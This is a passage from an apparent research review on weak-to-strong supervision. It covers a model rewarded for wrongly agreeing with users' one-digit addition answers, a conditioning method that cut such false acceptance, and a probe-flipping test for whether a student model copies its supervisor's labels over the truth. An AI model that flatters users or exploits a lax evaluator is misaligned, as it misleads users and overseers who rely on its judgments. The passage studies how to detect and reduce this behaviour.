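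These experiments use a pretrained model, not a weak-to-strong student, and unlike a supervisor's labels, the added features are uncorrelated with the truth. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several predictors, and pairing easy labelled examples with methods that need no labels, but neither reliably solved the problem.

One possible response is to teach the student how its answers depend on the quality of the evaluator. The prize organisers doubted this would work, because a model trained on a range of evaluators may behave badly when told about one that could never have produced its training data. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* provides a little evidence against this doubt. A model judged users' answers to one-digit additions and received a reward between 0.5 and 1.5 for wrongly agreeing with them. The prompt described how easily the evaluator was swayed. At test time, it described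 an evaluator stricter than any in training. The model wrongly accepted answers at an average rate of 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the descriptions. However, three of the nine training runs showed no improvement, and the stricter evaluator was only slightly beyond the training range on a single scale.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that if nobody can evaluate performance on the real task, nobody can directly measure whether good behaviour has carried over to it. Researchers can't test accuracy in that case, but they can still intervene by flipping *s* on questions with no known answer and counting how many of the student's answers change. They need correct answers to find a direction that separates the supervisor's label from the truth, but those answers can come from familiar questions.

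Flipping the direction that encodes the supervisor's label is a useful test on new inputs only if the direction still encodes that label there. Researchers can check whether it predicts the supervisor's labels on those inputs, but a direction that had come to encode the truth would also predict most of a competent supervisor's labels. If flipping the direction changes many answers, the student needs further investigation before anyone relies on it for those questions. If no answers change and the direction still encodes the supervisor's label, that is better evidence that the student doesn't use the label on unfamiliar questions than any number of null results on familiar ones.
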